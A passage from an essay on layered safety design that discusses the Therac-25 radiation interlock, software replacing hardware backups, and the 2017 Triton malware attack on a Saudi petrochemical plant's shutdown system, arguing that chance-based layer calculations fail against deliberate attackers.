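The eventual modifications included a hardware circuit that measures the radiation and stops the beam after one pulse if the level is unsafe. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware and software faults. It works regardless of why the beam is too strong. The patient still receives one pulse, so the circuit limits the harm but doesn't prevent the first dangerous command.

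Leveson reports in *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, that software still often replaces standard hardware backups in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapons. Where designers keep the hardware, software often controls it, so a backup that looks like a separate layer on a diagram may depend on the same code.

### Triton

In 2017, attackers used malware later named Triton against the shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The malware could reprogram the controllers meant to stop the plant in an emergency. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and investigators then discovered the attack.

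The shutdown system was separate from normal control in the usual engineering sense, but the attackers could reach it through the plant's computer network. Such connections are convenient for monitoring and maintenance, but they can also give an intruder a route to the control system, the operators' screens and the shutdown system.

Layer arithmetic is little use against such an attack because it treats the initial event and the failure of each layer as matters of chance. An attacker could disable the shutdown system first and then cause the event it was meant to stop, so a system that had worked in every test would still fail. Keeping its controllers off the network removes one route of attack, but someone still has to program and maintain them. A hard-wired circuit has no program to alter, but it can apply only simple rules, such as stopping a beam that is too strong.
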